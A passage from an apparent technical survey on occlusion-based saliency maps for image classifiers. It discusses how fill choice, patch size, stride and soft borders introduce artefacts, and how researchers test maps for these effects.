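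Balasubramanian and Feizi raise the same worry about a dog's snout, which an inpainter may redraw because a snout is the most likely thing to find there. Whether this is a fault depends on what the map is for. An inpainted map measures what a region adds to its surroundings. If the visible half of a car makes the other half predictable, the hidden half adds little information, and a low importance is correct in that sense. But the network may still use the pixels in that half, and the map can understate how much it relies on them.

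Inpainters also fail when they have too little context. Agarwal and Nguyen used the inpainter DeepFill-v1 to remove the bird from 50 photographs, and the results were convincing. When they kept the bird and filled in the background instead, the inpainter added feathers and beaks to the scenery. Chang and colleagues had also used their inpainter to fill in the background, and Agarwal and Nguyen attribute its weaker results to this. A small sliding patch avoids the problem, but LIME may not, because it covers about half the picture.

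The choice of fill should also take computing time into account. DeepFill-v1 took 0.2 seconds per image on one graphics processor, and Agarwal and Nguyen's sliding patch had 66 by 66 positions, so a single map at that speed needs almost 15 minutes of inpainting. The 2024 study by Blücher and colleagues used a diffusion model, a newer type of generator. Its fills preserved the network's confidence best but required far more computation.

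### When the fill looks like a class

A fill distorts a saliency map most when it resembles one of the network's other classes. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out the bird in photographs of prairie grouse, ResNet-50 frequently predicted "black grouse". They also report that it classified blacked-out bee eaters, which are brightly coloured birds, as kites or vultures. They had painted over the objects along their exact outlines, which left a dark, bird-shaped area in a bird's habitat. A map of the prairie grouse's probability would overstate the bird's importance, because part of the drop in probability would come from new evidence for black grouse.

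This error is the opposite of the obelisk's, where the fill supplies evidence for the right class and hides a real dependence. Black can therefore raise or lower a region's importance depending on which classes are black, so it has no fixed bias to subtract.

Similar confusions occur outside image classification. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which action to take, often from camera or game images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) studied which parts of the screen such agents used in games like Pong and Breakout. They avoided grey squares because these add colour and edges, and gave the example of a classifier that becomes more confident that an image shows an elephant when a grey square is added. Instead they used a spot of blur that fades out gradually and has no border. Blurring the ball in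 Pong spreads out its few pixels and makes its position uncertain.

Blur suited those games, but it failed with simulated robot arms. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained agents to control the arms and applied the same kind of blur. Some agents confused the blurred spot with the target they were meant to reach, so the map showed importance in places where there was nothing to hide. Dai and colleagues rightly treat this as a failing of the method and not necessarily of the agent.

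The error was harder to notice because Dai and colleagues, like Greydanus and colleagues, measured importance as the distance between the agent's outputs before and after covering part of the image. A distance is never negative, so adding a false target and hiding the real one both give a large positive value. A signed score for one particular action would at least have shown whether the covering pushed the agent towards or away from that action.

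The repair was to fill each covered spot with the same spot from an average of many frames from the agent's normal operation. This removed the artefacts in the examples shown. The method suits a fixed camera, where the table and the background stay still and averaging blurs out whatever moves. It can't be used for a varied collection such as holiday photographs, whose average is close to a uniform grey. An object that spends most of its time in one place will also leave a faint image in the average, so the fill will put back some of what it should remove.

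An agent may depend on colour in ways that its behaviour does not show. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find a goal in small mazes. In the main experiment the goal was a yellow line. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so the agents could detect the line through either channel, and which one they used was arbitrary. When 100 agents that differed only in their training seed had to choose between a red line and a green one in mazes with a black background, they split about evenly, though many had no strong preference.

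Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested coloured objects, not fills, so the following is an inference. If an agent finds its goal through the green channel, it may mistake a green patch for the goal, and also a white or grey patch, since both contain green. A magenta patch contains no green and might be harmless to this agent, but it could attract an agent that relies on red. So two agents trained the same way might need different fills. On a black background, a black patch would be the safest choice for both.

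### Five fills on radar images of floods

The most thorough recent comparison of fills uses radar images rather than photographs. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a U-Net, a convolutional network that labels every pixel, in this case as water or background. They used about 450 hand-labelled images of 512 by 512 pixels from Sen1Floods11, a collection of satellite radar images from eleven floods, and split them at random into 60% for training and 20% each for validation and testing. Water and mountain shadows both look dark in these images because they return little of the radar signal.

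They covered one region at a time and measured how far the probability of water fell across the area the network had labelled as water. They left out the covered pixels, so a patch's score reflected only its effect on the pixels around it. The patches were squares of 8, 32 or 128 pixels, or superpixels of similar size. Larger patches gave larger values. To compare fills, they used only 32-pixel squares that overlapped by half.

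The five fills were:

- the minimum value of each channel
- the mean of the background pixels in each channel
- a single value drawn at random from a distribution fitted to the patch's surroundings
- a patch from another image in the dataset
- the patch's own pixels, shuffled

They repeated the last three several times and averaged the maps.

Filling with the minimum value produced the most distinctive maps. Nearly everything came out as important, and dry background more so than water, because a very low radar value looks like water. A patch of it on dry land creates a false pond with a sharp contrast at its edge, and the network labels the real water nearby less accurately. The importance values were also almost constant across each image's background, as one would expect if they depended mainly on the fill rather than on what it covered.

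To check the maps, Schlegel and Hänsch erased regions in order of importance and measured the quality of the water labels. They had to leave out images with heavy cloud, which reduced this test to 44 images. With the ranking from the minimum fill, the labels stayed good through much of the erasing. In scenes with little water, they collapsed only after about 85 to 95% of the regions had been erased, when the erasing reached the water. The highest-ranked regions were therefore not the ones the labels depended on most.

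This check is weaker than it looks. Schlegel and Hänsch's printed formula for label quality appears to include the erased pixels, and they erased water by painting it with the background's average. A network that then labels those pixels as background scores lower even if it is working perfectly, so the test favours any map that ranks water first. The near-constant values under the minimum are better evidence against it, because they don't depend on this score.

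The background mean, the local value and the borrowed patch gave broadly similar maps, but the three fills are less different than they sound. Most of the dataset is dry land, so a value drawn from the neighbourhood or a patch drawn from another image is usually dry land too. Averaged over several draws, all three replace the region with background. Their agreement therefore shows that the maps don't depend on the details of the background fill, but a different kind of fill could still give different maps.

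These fills also did not give one consistent account of the network. Schlegel and Hänsch sorted the images into five groups by the amount and shape of the water and by the pattern of importance. When the fill was the background mean, water supported the network's answer in two groups and counted against it in the other three. They suggest that replacing a bright, rough spot inside a lake can make the rest of the lake easier to recognise, while replacing clean dark water removes useful evidence. This is possible, but the study has no independent record of what the network used in each scene.

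Shuffling the pixels within each patch produced maps that highlighted shorelines and rivers narrower than the patch. Shuffling changed little inside a lake or a field, because shuffled water still has the values of water. At a shoreline, it mixed water with land and destroyed the boundary. The shuffled maps did well in the erasing test on scenes with small, scattered pools, but Schlegel and Hänsch warn that this may be a coincidence, since a small pool is almost all shoreline.

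They had first tried to erase regions by adding Gaussian noise, but the network labelled the noisy regions as water whatever had been there, and it no longer detected real water reliably. The noise would therefore have acted as evidence for water, one of only two classes. They switched to painting water with the average background colour and background with the average water colour, which at least makes the direction of the change known.

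The study covers one network and one task with only two classes. Any fill is likely to resemble one of the two, which may make the problem worse than it is with a thousand classes. The finding that a fill has a meaning in the data should still apply to other networks and tasks. A pixel value of zero may be a shadow in a photograph or water in a radar image, and someone who knows the data can often predict which class the fill will favour.

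### Choosing a fill by score

Two recent methods replace this kind of judgement with a measurement. Both cover random parts of many images and select the fill that disturbs the network least.

Blücher and colleagues call their number the R-OMS score, for "reference out-of-model-scope". They divide an image into *n* regions, cover them one after another in random order, and note the probability of the class that the network chose for the untouched image:

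R-OMS = average over random orders of (1/*n*) × Σ *P*(original class with *s* regions covered), for *s* = 0 to *n*

A high score means that the network keeps predicting the original class as regions are filled in. It matters that the formula uses the original class, because a score based on whichever class was most probable would also be high for a fill that made the network confidently predict "checkerboard".

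One study compared five fills: the dataset mean, patches from training images, colours drawn from the image, simple inpainting that spreads in the surrounding pixels, and a diffusion model. The diffusion model scored highest on both ResNet-50 networks, and patches from training images scored low. The mean scored low on the standard network but did well on a version with a more modern training recipe, which had learned to ignore flat patches. Because a fill's score can depend on the network, looking at the covered image is not enough to judge the fill.

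*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a framework for explaining models that read documents, uses the other rule, which is to choose the fill with the smallest average loss of performance. For each candidate fill, they replace 10%, 25%, 40% and 80% of the input at random, using three random seeds, and measure accuracy or a similar figure. Because their models take in text and layout as well as the page image, they average over all combinations of fills for the other inputs. For the page image in LayoutLMv3, a document model, the mean disturbed the results less than a random image did.

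Their argument is that every fill removes information, so any extra loss under one fill is more likely to come from its strangeness than from the removal. This holds only if the fills remove the same amount. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 94% on untouched images, and these (invented) figures when parts are covered:

| Share covered | Mean | Random image | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 92% | 94% |
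| 25% | 91% | 86% | 93% |
| 40% | 88% | 78% | 92% |
| 80% | 70% | 50% | 85% |
| Average loss | 8.5 points | 17.5 points | 3 points |

Blur is the best fill under the rule, and would be even if its only advantage were that the model can still use information from the blurred parts. In the extreme case, the best fill under either rule is the region's original pixels. They cause no loss of accuracy and give the highest R-OMS score possible when nothing is covered, but every value in the occlusion map would be zero.

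Blücher and colleagues describe the score as tracking how much information about the original image remains accessible to the network. They also found that the simple fills scored higher when the regions followed the outlines of objects, although the fills themselves were no more neutral. They connect this increase with earlier work on information leaking through the shape of the mask.

Some support for the score comes from comparing the diffusion fill with dropping the covered patches from a vision transformer's input, which certainly removes their content and adds no pixels. The two methods gave closely similar scores and similar activations inside the network. If the diffusion model had been redrawing much of the hidden evidence, it should have scored clearly higher than dropping. This is good evidence that the inpainter redrew little of that evidence in tests on that transformer, but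 it doesn't show that the score is reliable in general, since a leaky fill can also score well.

The objection applies less to the comparison that Saifullah and colleagues made for page images. The mean and a random image both remove the covered content completely, so the difference between them probably reflects how much each one disturbs the model. The rule is sound when every fill on the shortlist removes the content completely, but not once the list includes blur, shuffling or inpainting.

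A separate test for leaks is to cover the whole image with the fill and measure the probability of the original class. This should be near chance, but Agarwal and Nguyen measured 0.32 for blur, which is far above it. The test is too easy for an inpainter, because a fully covered image leaves it nothing to copy from. For inpainting, it is better to cover half of an object and inspect the result, because a redrawn object is easy to see.

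A reasonable way to combine the two kinds of test is to discard the fills that leak, then choose the remaining fill with the highest R-OMS score or the smallest loss of accuracy. The tests should cover as much of each image as will be covered when making the map, since both rules as published rely on heavily covered images.

### Which fill for which image

The suggestions below are starting points. No study has compared all these fills in all these situations, and several rows are based on a single experiment or on inference from how the fill works.

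| Situation | Fill to try first | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph, network not trained on covered images | Channel mean, then several colours drawn from the photograph | Grey stands out on snow, grass and other strong colours |
| Network whose training included grey patches | The same grey | Tolerance may not extend to black, as with EfficientNet |
| Object close to grey or black, such as an obelisk | Local average of the surroundings | The fill takes the object's colour if the patch lies inside it |
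| White digits or shapes on black | Black | White can erase the edges of what remains |
| Whole object to be removed from a natural scene | Inpainting | Traces of the object, and high computing cost |
| Part of an object | Channel mean, with inpainting as a comparison | An inpainter may redraw the hidden part |
| Radar and other measurements | Mean of the class that is not under study | The minimum or noise may itself look like a class |
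| Fixed camera, as with a robot arm | Average frame | Ghosts of objects that rarely move |
| Small moving objects in a simple game | Soft local blur | The blurred spot may pass for a target |
| Question about texture or boundaries only | Shuffled pixels | Says nothing about reliance on colour |
| Scanned documents | Mean of the page images | Tested against only one other image fill, in LayoutLMv3 |

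## Choosing the size, shape and border of the patch

Seventy-five patches of 16 by 16 pixels cover 19,200 pixels, or 38% of a 224 by 224 image. If no two patches touch, their borders add up to 75 × 64 = 4,800 pixels. A single square of the same area is about 139 pixels wide and has a border of 554 pixels. The scattered patches therefore give edge-sensitive filters almost nine times as much border to respond to.

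Jain and colleagues blacked out 75 such patches in some of the photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified as crosswords and jigsaw puzzles. Their patches lay on a 14 by 14 grid, so some touched. Picking 75 of the 196 cells at random gives an average border of about 2,770 pixels between the blacked-out cells and the rest of the photograph, still five times the border of the single square.

For square patches that don't touch, the total border is 4 × covered area ÷ patch width, so wider patches mean less border. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiments with patches 14, 28, 32 and 56 pixels wide and found missingness bias at every size, but less with very large patches. This is consistent with border length causing the bias, since 56-pixel patches have two sevenths of the border of 16-pixel patches covering the same area. But a few large squares also look less like a crossword than many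 small ones do, so the result doesn't establish the cause.

### Random patches against the most important ones

Covering the most important parts of an image first should hurt a classifier more than covering random parts. Balasubramanian and Feizi found the opposite with painted squares. They ranked the regions of each image with existing saliency maps and compared the areas under the accuracy curve for different covering orders. These are the results for an ordinary ResNet-50:

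| Regions and fill | Random order | Most salient first |
|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel squares, black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| 16-pixel squares, grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| 16-pixel squares, layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |
| SLIC superpixels, black | 0.347 | 0.200 |
| SLIC superpixels, grey | 0.418 | 0.234 |
| SLIC superpixels, layer masking | 0.542 | 0.294 |

(SLIC is a common algorithm for cutting an image into superpixels.)

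Balasubramanian and Feizi explain the reversal by the pattern of the squares. Random squares form a scattered, maze-like pattern, while the most salient squares tend to cluster on the object in one blob. With black paint, seven of the eight networks they tested showed the reversal, the exception being the ResNet-50 whose training had included greyed-out regions. With layer masking, which removes exactly the same pixels, all eight showed the expected order. The extra damage from random squares therefore comes from the paint rather than from leaving no part of the object whole.

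Border length can't be the whole explanation, though. Each image had roughly 200 superpixels, about as many as there were squares, and a superpixel's irregular outline is unlikely to be much shorter than that of a square of equal area. Yet random black superpixels lowered accuracy far less than random black squares. With layer masking, the two shapes gave almost the same accuracy, which again suggests that the black fill is responsible. Perhaps the squares lower accuracy more because their regular grid resembles a crossword, or perhaps superpixel borders add fewer new edges because they mostly follow edges already in the photograph. The accuracy figures fit both explanations.

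### The broken-mask experiment

An outline can also help a network, and may have helped ResNet-50 when it still recognised sunglasses and obelisks that had been painted over. Balasubramanian and Feizi designed an experiment to measure how much a network uses such outlines.

They took photographs that the network classified correctly and that came with an object mask. They covered the object along its exact outline and measured the accuracy. Then they cut the mask into four quarters of 112 by 112 pixels, moved each quarter to the opposite corner, covered the original photograph with this rearranged mask and measured the accuracy again. A disc in the middle of the mask becomes four quarter-discs in the corners, so the colour, the area and the length of the curved border stay the same but the shape is no longer a disc.

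Breaking the mask also uncovers much of the object, which usually raises accuracy regardless of the outline. The size of the rise for a single fill therefore reveals little about the effect of the outline. Comparing fills is more informative, because the broken mask uncovers the same pixels with each one. If a network can recognise the object from its outline painted in a given fill, its accuracy is already fairly high with the exact mask and has less room to rise.

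Suppose that accuracy on sunglasses rises by 55 points with layer masking (from 15% to 70%), but by only 20 points with black paint (from 45% to 65%). These figures are invented. If black paint does the same general harm in both positions, the network gained the 35-point difference from the sunglasses-shaped black patch.

Averaged over all classes, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the exact mask and the highest with the broken one. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy rose much less from the exact mask to the broken one with black or grey paint than with layer masking, so the network was evidently still identifying the class from the painted area. The outline may not be the only clue, because the paint can be close to the object's own colour. Painting the same outlines in magenta would help to separate the effects of outline and colour.

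For T-shirts, accuracy could even fall when the mask was broken. Someone who tried only the exact mask might conclude that the network recognises T-shirts by the people wearing them, when it was partly recognising the T-shirt shape of the mask itself.

There is separate evidence that a patch's outline alone can affect a network. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) optimised the outline of a patch while keeping its colour fixed, and the resulting patches hid people from object detectors. Such a search finds the most disruptive outlines, so an ordinary square will rarely have as strong an effect. Still, Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that nobody knows in advance whether a network associates a plain rectangle with a class such as "crate".

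Training on grey patches doesn't remove the reliance on outlines. Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated the experiment on the ResNet-50 trained that way. Its average accuracy under grey or black paint was now at least as high as under layer masking, but for sunglasses and megaliths the rise was still smaller with paint. This is probably because the outlines of random training patches have nothing to do with the class, so the network can learn that grey areas are harmless without having to ignore an informative outline.

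The outline matters less for objects that fill most of the picture, such as a pizza or a crate, because the mask's shape reveals little. For these classes, accuracy under the exact mask was low with every fill. With the broken mask, grey paint worked best on the grey-trained network.

### How large a patch

A large patch merges separate causes. Suppose that covering one particular pixel lowers the score by 1, that no other pixel matters, and that a patch of width *w* slides along in steps of one pixel. If the software averages overlapping patches, as Captum does, the value at a horizontal distance *d* from the decisive pixel is the share of the patches there that also covered the decisive pixel:

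map value = 1 − *d*/*w*, down to zero at *d* = *w*

With a 45-pixel patch, a single decisive pixel therefore becomes a blob almost 90 pixels wide. If two such pixels are 45 pixels apart in the same row and their effects add, the value between them, at distance *d* from the first, is (1 − *d*/45) + *d*/45 = 1, so the map shows one flat bar instead of two peaks. Two equal causes are distinguishable only when the distance between them exceeds the width of the patch.

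A small patch gives a sharper map but a weaker signal. It may hide too little to change the output noticeably, as in the watermark example, where smaller boxes made the corner disappear from the map. A small patch also has more border relative to its area. A 16-pixel patch hides four pixels for every pixel of border, while a 45-pixel patch hides about eleven. If the effect of the hidden content grows with area and the artefact grows with the border, the artefact makes up a larger share of the measured effect when the patch is small.

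In published work, researchers mostly choose the patch size by judgement. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a popular gradient-based heat map, compared occlusion maps for "tiger cat" with patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35 as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Those criteria describe how the maps look, and a smooth map can still contain many artefacts. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of brain recordings, gives reasons closer to the ones above. It covers 50 samples of a signal at a time, because a much larger window could obscure local patterns and a much smaller one might barely disturb a pattern that is spread out in time.

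Patch size can change what an occlusion map appears to show. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) slid patches of different sizes over a photograph to which a ResNet-50 had given a probability of 0.535 for "match stick". The area of positive evidence around the flame grew as the patch grew. They also found that the sensitivity of explanation methods to such settings doesn't show up in accuracy scores averaged over a dataset. A patch size that scores well on average may therefore be a poor choice for a particular photograph.

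When a method covers many regions at once, the best region size depends on the fill. Blücher and colleagues divided images into between 10 and 500 regions. With flat colours and borrowed patches, ResNet-50's confidence fell less when the regions were few and large. Inpainting showed the opposite trend, because a small gap is easier to fill convincingly. So anyone who switches LIME from a grey fill to an inpainter should also reconsider the size of the regions.

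RISE, which covers images with random grids, has a similar trade-off between detail and noise. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) reports that grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side converge quickly but give coarse maps, while grids with more than 12 give noisy maps unless RISE uses over 10,000 altered images. On a 224-pixel image, those limits correspond to cells about 37 and 19 pixels wide. Small random cells also seldom cover a whole feature at once.

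The stride matters less than the size, but it should be smaller than the patch's width. Patches laid edge to edge can split a feature, and covering either half alone may have little effect. The EEG study moved its window by half its length, which made the transitions between neighbouring windows less abrupt. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, a stride of 16 takes 169 runs of the model and a stride of 8 takes 625. A smaller stride makes the map smoother, but it can't separate causes that the patch is too wide to separate.

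### Superpixels and other shapes

Superpixels can follow the edges of objects, so a region covering a dog's ear hides the ear and little else. They also produce tidier maps. Balasubramanian and Feizi ran LIME with a grey fill on 512 images and measured how well the importance scores matched the object's position, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Squares scored 0.078 and SLIC superpixels 0.171. With layer masking instead of the grey fill, the scores were 0.250 and 0.280, so most of the advantage of superpixels disappeared. Scoring maps this way also assumes that the background is irrelevant.

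But a region that follows an object's shape also reveals its outline. Blücher and colleagues found that simple fills scored higher on such regions, but they conclude that object-shaped segments are generally not worth the extra computation and can even worsen results when the fill is a diffusion model. Tests that delete pixels in order of importance have the same kind of leak, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a separate evaluation to guard against it.

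Superpixels don't get rid of missingness bias either. When Jain and colleagues blacked out 50 superpixels in images that had more than 130, ResNet-50's predictions still became much worse.

A simpler shape, such as a rectangle around the object, reveals less of the outline but covers more of the surroundings. A rectangle over a pair of sunglasses may also hide the nose and ears, so the map can't show whether the network relied on the sunglasses or the face. Sakowicz tried a compromise for RISE, replacing the square cells with random polygons drawn without regard to the image's content. This improved the maps modestly in tests that insert or delete pixels. In a test of whether the map's peak fell on the object, it helped only when the cells were large.

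### Soft borders

A soft border fades from photograph to fill over several pixels. In the earlier example, a black patch on an average background gave a brightness step of −6.0 between neighbouring pixels. Spreading that change evenly over 8 pixels reduces each step to −0.75. For a filter that compares neighbouring pixels, a step that small may not stand out from the ordinary texture of a photograph. But a filter that spans 7 pixels covers most of the fade and still responds strongly. A narrow fade helps least in later layers, because they combine information from wider areas.

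A faded border leaves some of the content visible. If an 8-pixel fade lies inside a 45-pixel patch, the fully covered core is 29 pixels wide and makes up only 42% of the patch. In the rest, the network receives a paler version of the photograph, with weaker but often still recognisable edges. Putting the fade outside the patch keeps all 45 pixels fully covered, but the patch then affects an area 61 pixels wide and the map loses sharpness.

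It is hard to say how much soft borders help in practice. RISE uses them, but it also differs from other methods in how it samples regions and computes importance, so its success doesn't prove that soft borders work. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2025) tried to find out which of these components matters. The earlier version of the study, *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024), describes tests of many combinations of methods for sampling the masks, dividing the image, smoothing the masks and calculating importance from the scores. The regions were either squares on a grid or SLIC superpixels.

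They mainly conclude that the division of the image and the smoothing affect the quality of an explanation more than the choice of method does. Someone deciding between LIME and RISE should therefore spend at least as much time on the regions and their borders. The title of the earlier version also credits smooth edges with improving the explanations. Sakowicz's comparison of RISE settings can't confirm this, because in RISE the fade gets wider as the cells get larger, so a coarse map may come from either the larger cells or the wider fade.

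### Picking size, stride and border

The steps below follow from the evidence above, but nobody seems to have tested them as a complete procedure. Measurements in pixels are for a 224-pixel image.

1. Decide what the map should tell apart. To distinguish a dog's eyes from its nose, the patch must be narrower than the distance between them. Without a specific question, 32 pixels is a reasonable start.
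2. Make the map again at half and at twice that width. A region that matters only under the largest patch may contain several clues that can stand in for one another. If the smallest patch highlights scattered spots that vanish at the other sizes, suspect the border.
3. Set the stride to half the patch width, then halve it once. If the peaks move noticeably, keep the finer stride.
4. Start with a hard border, then add a fade of about 8 pixels outside the patch, so that the fully covered core stays the same size. If a region's importance drops sharply even though the patch now hides slightly more, the hard edge was probably responsible for part of it.
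5. Use squares for a general map. To cover one whole object, compare its exact outline with a rectangle around it. If the score falls much further with the rectangle, either the outline was giving the object away or the rectangle has hidden something else that matters. The broken-mask comparison can help to decide between these if layer masking is available.
6. If the method covers many regions at once, prefer fewer and larger regions with a flat colour, and smaller ones with an inpainter.
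7. Publish the patch width, the stride, the shape and the width of any fade with the map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that a heat map has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it, and for an occlusion map these settings are among them.

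## Testing a map for fill artefacts

A finished occlusion map does not show how much of each score change came from the fill, so finding out requires further comparisons. Repeating the map with other fills takes the least work, and training a separate detector for out-of-distribution images takes the most.

### Repeat the map with other fills

At any one position, a black patch and a grey patch hide exactly the same pixels. If *a* and *b* are two fills, the importance values they give differ by:

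(importance with *a*) − (importance with *b*) = *f*(*x* with *b*) − *f*(*x* with *a*)

The score of the uncovered image, *f*(*x*), is part of both importance values, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Both patches remove the same content, so any difference comes from the fills alone, including how each contrasts with the photograph around it. The test doesn't require knowing what the network should be using. For a map with 441 positions, each extra fill requires 441 more runs.

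Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog on a lawn a logit of 9.0 for "Labrador". The table gives invented logits after covering two regions, with the importance in brackets.

| Region covered | Black | Mean grey | Green from the lawn | Spread of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 4.1 (4.9) | 4.4 (4.6) | 4.2 (4.8) | 0.3 |
| Lawn | 6.4 (2.6) | 8.3 (0.7) | 9.2 (−0.2) | 2.8 |

The muzzle's importance is stable across fills. With the black fill alone, the lawn would look about half as important as the muzzle, but switching from black to green changes the lawn's importance by 9.2 − 6.4 = 2.8 and reverses its sign. The check doesn't show which of the lawn's three values is right, if any, but a second map of the spread across fills at each position would mark all such unstable places.

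This works only if the fills are opaque. With blur or inpainting, a difference from the black-fill result could come from content that only the black patch removed.

Agreement between fills is weaker evidence than disagreement, because comparing fills can't reveal an effect they all share. If a square outline lowers the logit by 1.5 whatever its colour, a patch over clear sky gets an importance of 1.5 with every fill and looks stable. Softening or resizing the patch may expose this. Black, grey and white fills also all lack colour, so it makes sense to include at least one strong colour.

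Jain and colleagues applied this check to LIME with eight extreme colours, made by setting each of red, green and blue to either zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two lists of regions that LIME ranked highest, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on either. Averaged over 10,000 images, ResNet-50's lists overlapped hardly more than random ones. Two random lists of 20 squares out of 196 have about two squares in common, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05.

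This is a bad result for LIME on an ordinary ResNet-50, but colour may not explain all of it. LIME covers random sets of regions, so two runs with the same colour can also disagree, and Jain and colleagues don't report by how much. The colours were harsher than most people would choose, and LIME covers about half of the image at a time. Two maps made by covering a single patch at a time, each with a different moderate colour, should agree more.

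*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (Brunke, Agrawal and George, 2021) examined random variation by making each RISE map for ResNet-50 three times, with new random masks each time. With RISE's usual grid settings and 32,768 masks per run, the three maps were close enough to meet the paper's cutoff for only 389 of 1,000 images. The researchers chose the cutoff themselves, setting it at the most common distance between maps in their sample, so many images were bound to fail. Still, each run used four times as many masks as RISE normally uses with this network.

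Brunke and colleagues then compared fills, using only images whose maps had stabilised. The fills were black, mid-grey, white, a blurred copy of the image and the colour that becomes zero after preprocessing. In one photograph, the number of people the map highlighted depended on the fill. In another, the map highlighted a bird's left wing with one fill and its feet with a different fill. They conclude that nobody should use such methods in practice. That goes further than their evidence, since they picked four examples to show that maps can contradict each other and did not measure how often this happens.

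LIME and RISE use random masks, so their maps can vary between runs even when the fill stays the same. Anyone checking these methods should first repeat the map with the same fill and new masks to measure that variation. Only a larger difference between maps made with different fills points to the fill. A sliding patch involves no random choices, so with a fixed fill its map should be the same each time.

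### Cover regions that should not matter

If covering a bare wall lowers the score for "dog" as much as covering the dog's ear, either the network uses the wall or the patch itself lowers the score. With a sliding patch, this comparison needs no extra runs because the map already includes values for the wall, but someone has to spend time deciding which areas are irrelevant.

If the 60 patch positions on the wall have importance values from −0.4 to 0.9, a value of 0.8 on the dog's collar is poor evidence that the collar matters. The comparison is fairest when the wall and the collar have similar brightness and texture, because a patch's border can add more activation on a plain area than on a busy one.

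This check is weak because it assumes part of the answer that the map was meant to provide. A network may well use a lawn as evidence for a dog. Swapping fills helps here too. If the lawn stays important under black, grey and green fills, the network may really be using it, but if its importance drops sharply under green, the earlier value came mostly from the fill.

Jain and colleagues ran a large version of the test, ranking the 16-pixel squares of each image by a ResNet-50 saliency map and removing the least salient first. For ResNet-50 they painted the squares black. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, they used token dropping, which removes the squares from the input list. ResNet-50 soon changed its predictions, despite losing only supposedly unimportant squares, while ViT-S kept most of its predictions with large parts of the image gone. Jain and colleagues call saliency a rough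 guide to relevance, and some of the low-ranked squares surely contained useful evidence. But ViT-S lost the same squares, so losing them can't have made the images unrecognisable.

They also tried a more natural version, in which the irrelevant region was a person. The networks had to list all the objects in each of 21,634 photographs that contained people. They covered the parts of each person that lay outside the boxes around other objects, then compared the lists of other objects before and after. ResNet-50's lists changed more than ViT-S's. Some change is legitimate, because a person is a good clue that a tie or a skateboard is nearby. The two networks may rely on such clues to different degrees, so the result is consistent with a fill artefact but doesn't prove there is one.

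This error could have serious consequences in medical imaging. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, a vision transformer correctly classified a brain scan as showing a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant areas changed the answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still fully visible. Across many scans, predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the black patches avoided the central area, where tumours were most likely. Black is the normal background of these scans, so even a fill that is common in the data can mislead a network when it appears in the wrong place. The example also shows that painted patches can mislead vision transformers.

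*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) includes further examples of partly covered images that ResNet-50 misclassifies but vision transformers classify correctly when the covered tokens are discarded. ResNet-50's wrong labels are plausible, so a reader may mistake them for a real effect of hiding part of the image. This makes them harder to spot as errors than a photograph of a flatworm labelled as a crossword.

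### Count the predicted classes

One way to check for fill artefacts is to cover regions in many unrelated images, record the predicted class for each and see whether the same unexpected class keeps appearing. One unexpected label is weak evidence, but if the same one appears on hundreds of images, the patches are probably the cause because they are the obvious thing the images have in common.

Jain and colleagues used 10,000 images, every fifth one in ImageNet's validation set. On the uncovered images, ResNet-50 and ViT-S both spread their predictions roughly evenly over the 1,000 classes. As black squares replaced more of each image, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards the maze, crossword puzzle and carton classes. This happened whether the squares covered the most salient regions first, the least salient first or random ones. For ViT-S, they dropped the tokens for the removed regions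 instead of blacking them out, and its predictions stayed spread almost evenly.

They summarised the spread as entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally common and zero when every image gets the same label. An even spread over 1,000 classes has an entropy of about 10 bits, while an even spread over 30 classes has about 4.9 bits.

The new labels could be evenly spread and still be nonsense, so whenever covering changed a prediction, they also measured how close the new label was to the original in WordNet. WordNet is a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings, in which "beagle" is closer to "collie" than to "carton". When a quarter of the image (49 squares) was black, plenty of the dog was still visible, but ResNet-50's new labels were already largely unrelated to the picture. The new labels from ViT-S usually stayed related.

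The main comparison changes both the network and the way of removing squares. An extra experiment partly separates the two. ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50 when black squares were painted on its input, and dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further, so the type of network and the removal method both matter. ResNet-18, InceptionV3, VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks gave similar results to the standard ResNet-50.

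Replacing black with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel changed the results little. Blur caused less bias, probably partly because it leaves some of the content recognisable.

The results above concern heavily covered images. A single 45-pixel patch will often leave the top class unchanged, so there is nothing to count. A more sensitive test, which these studies did not use, records the class whose logit rises most at each patch position. If "crossword puzzle" rises most in images of dogs, cars and teapots alike, the patch is supplying evidence for that class. If "tennis ball" rises only in images that contain a tennis ball, the patch has probably just hidden evidence for other classes.

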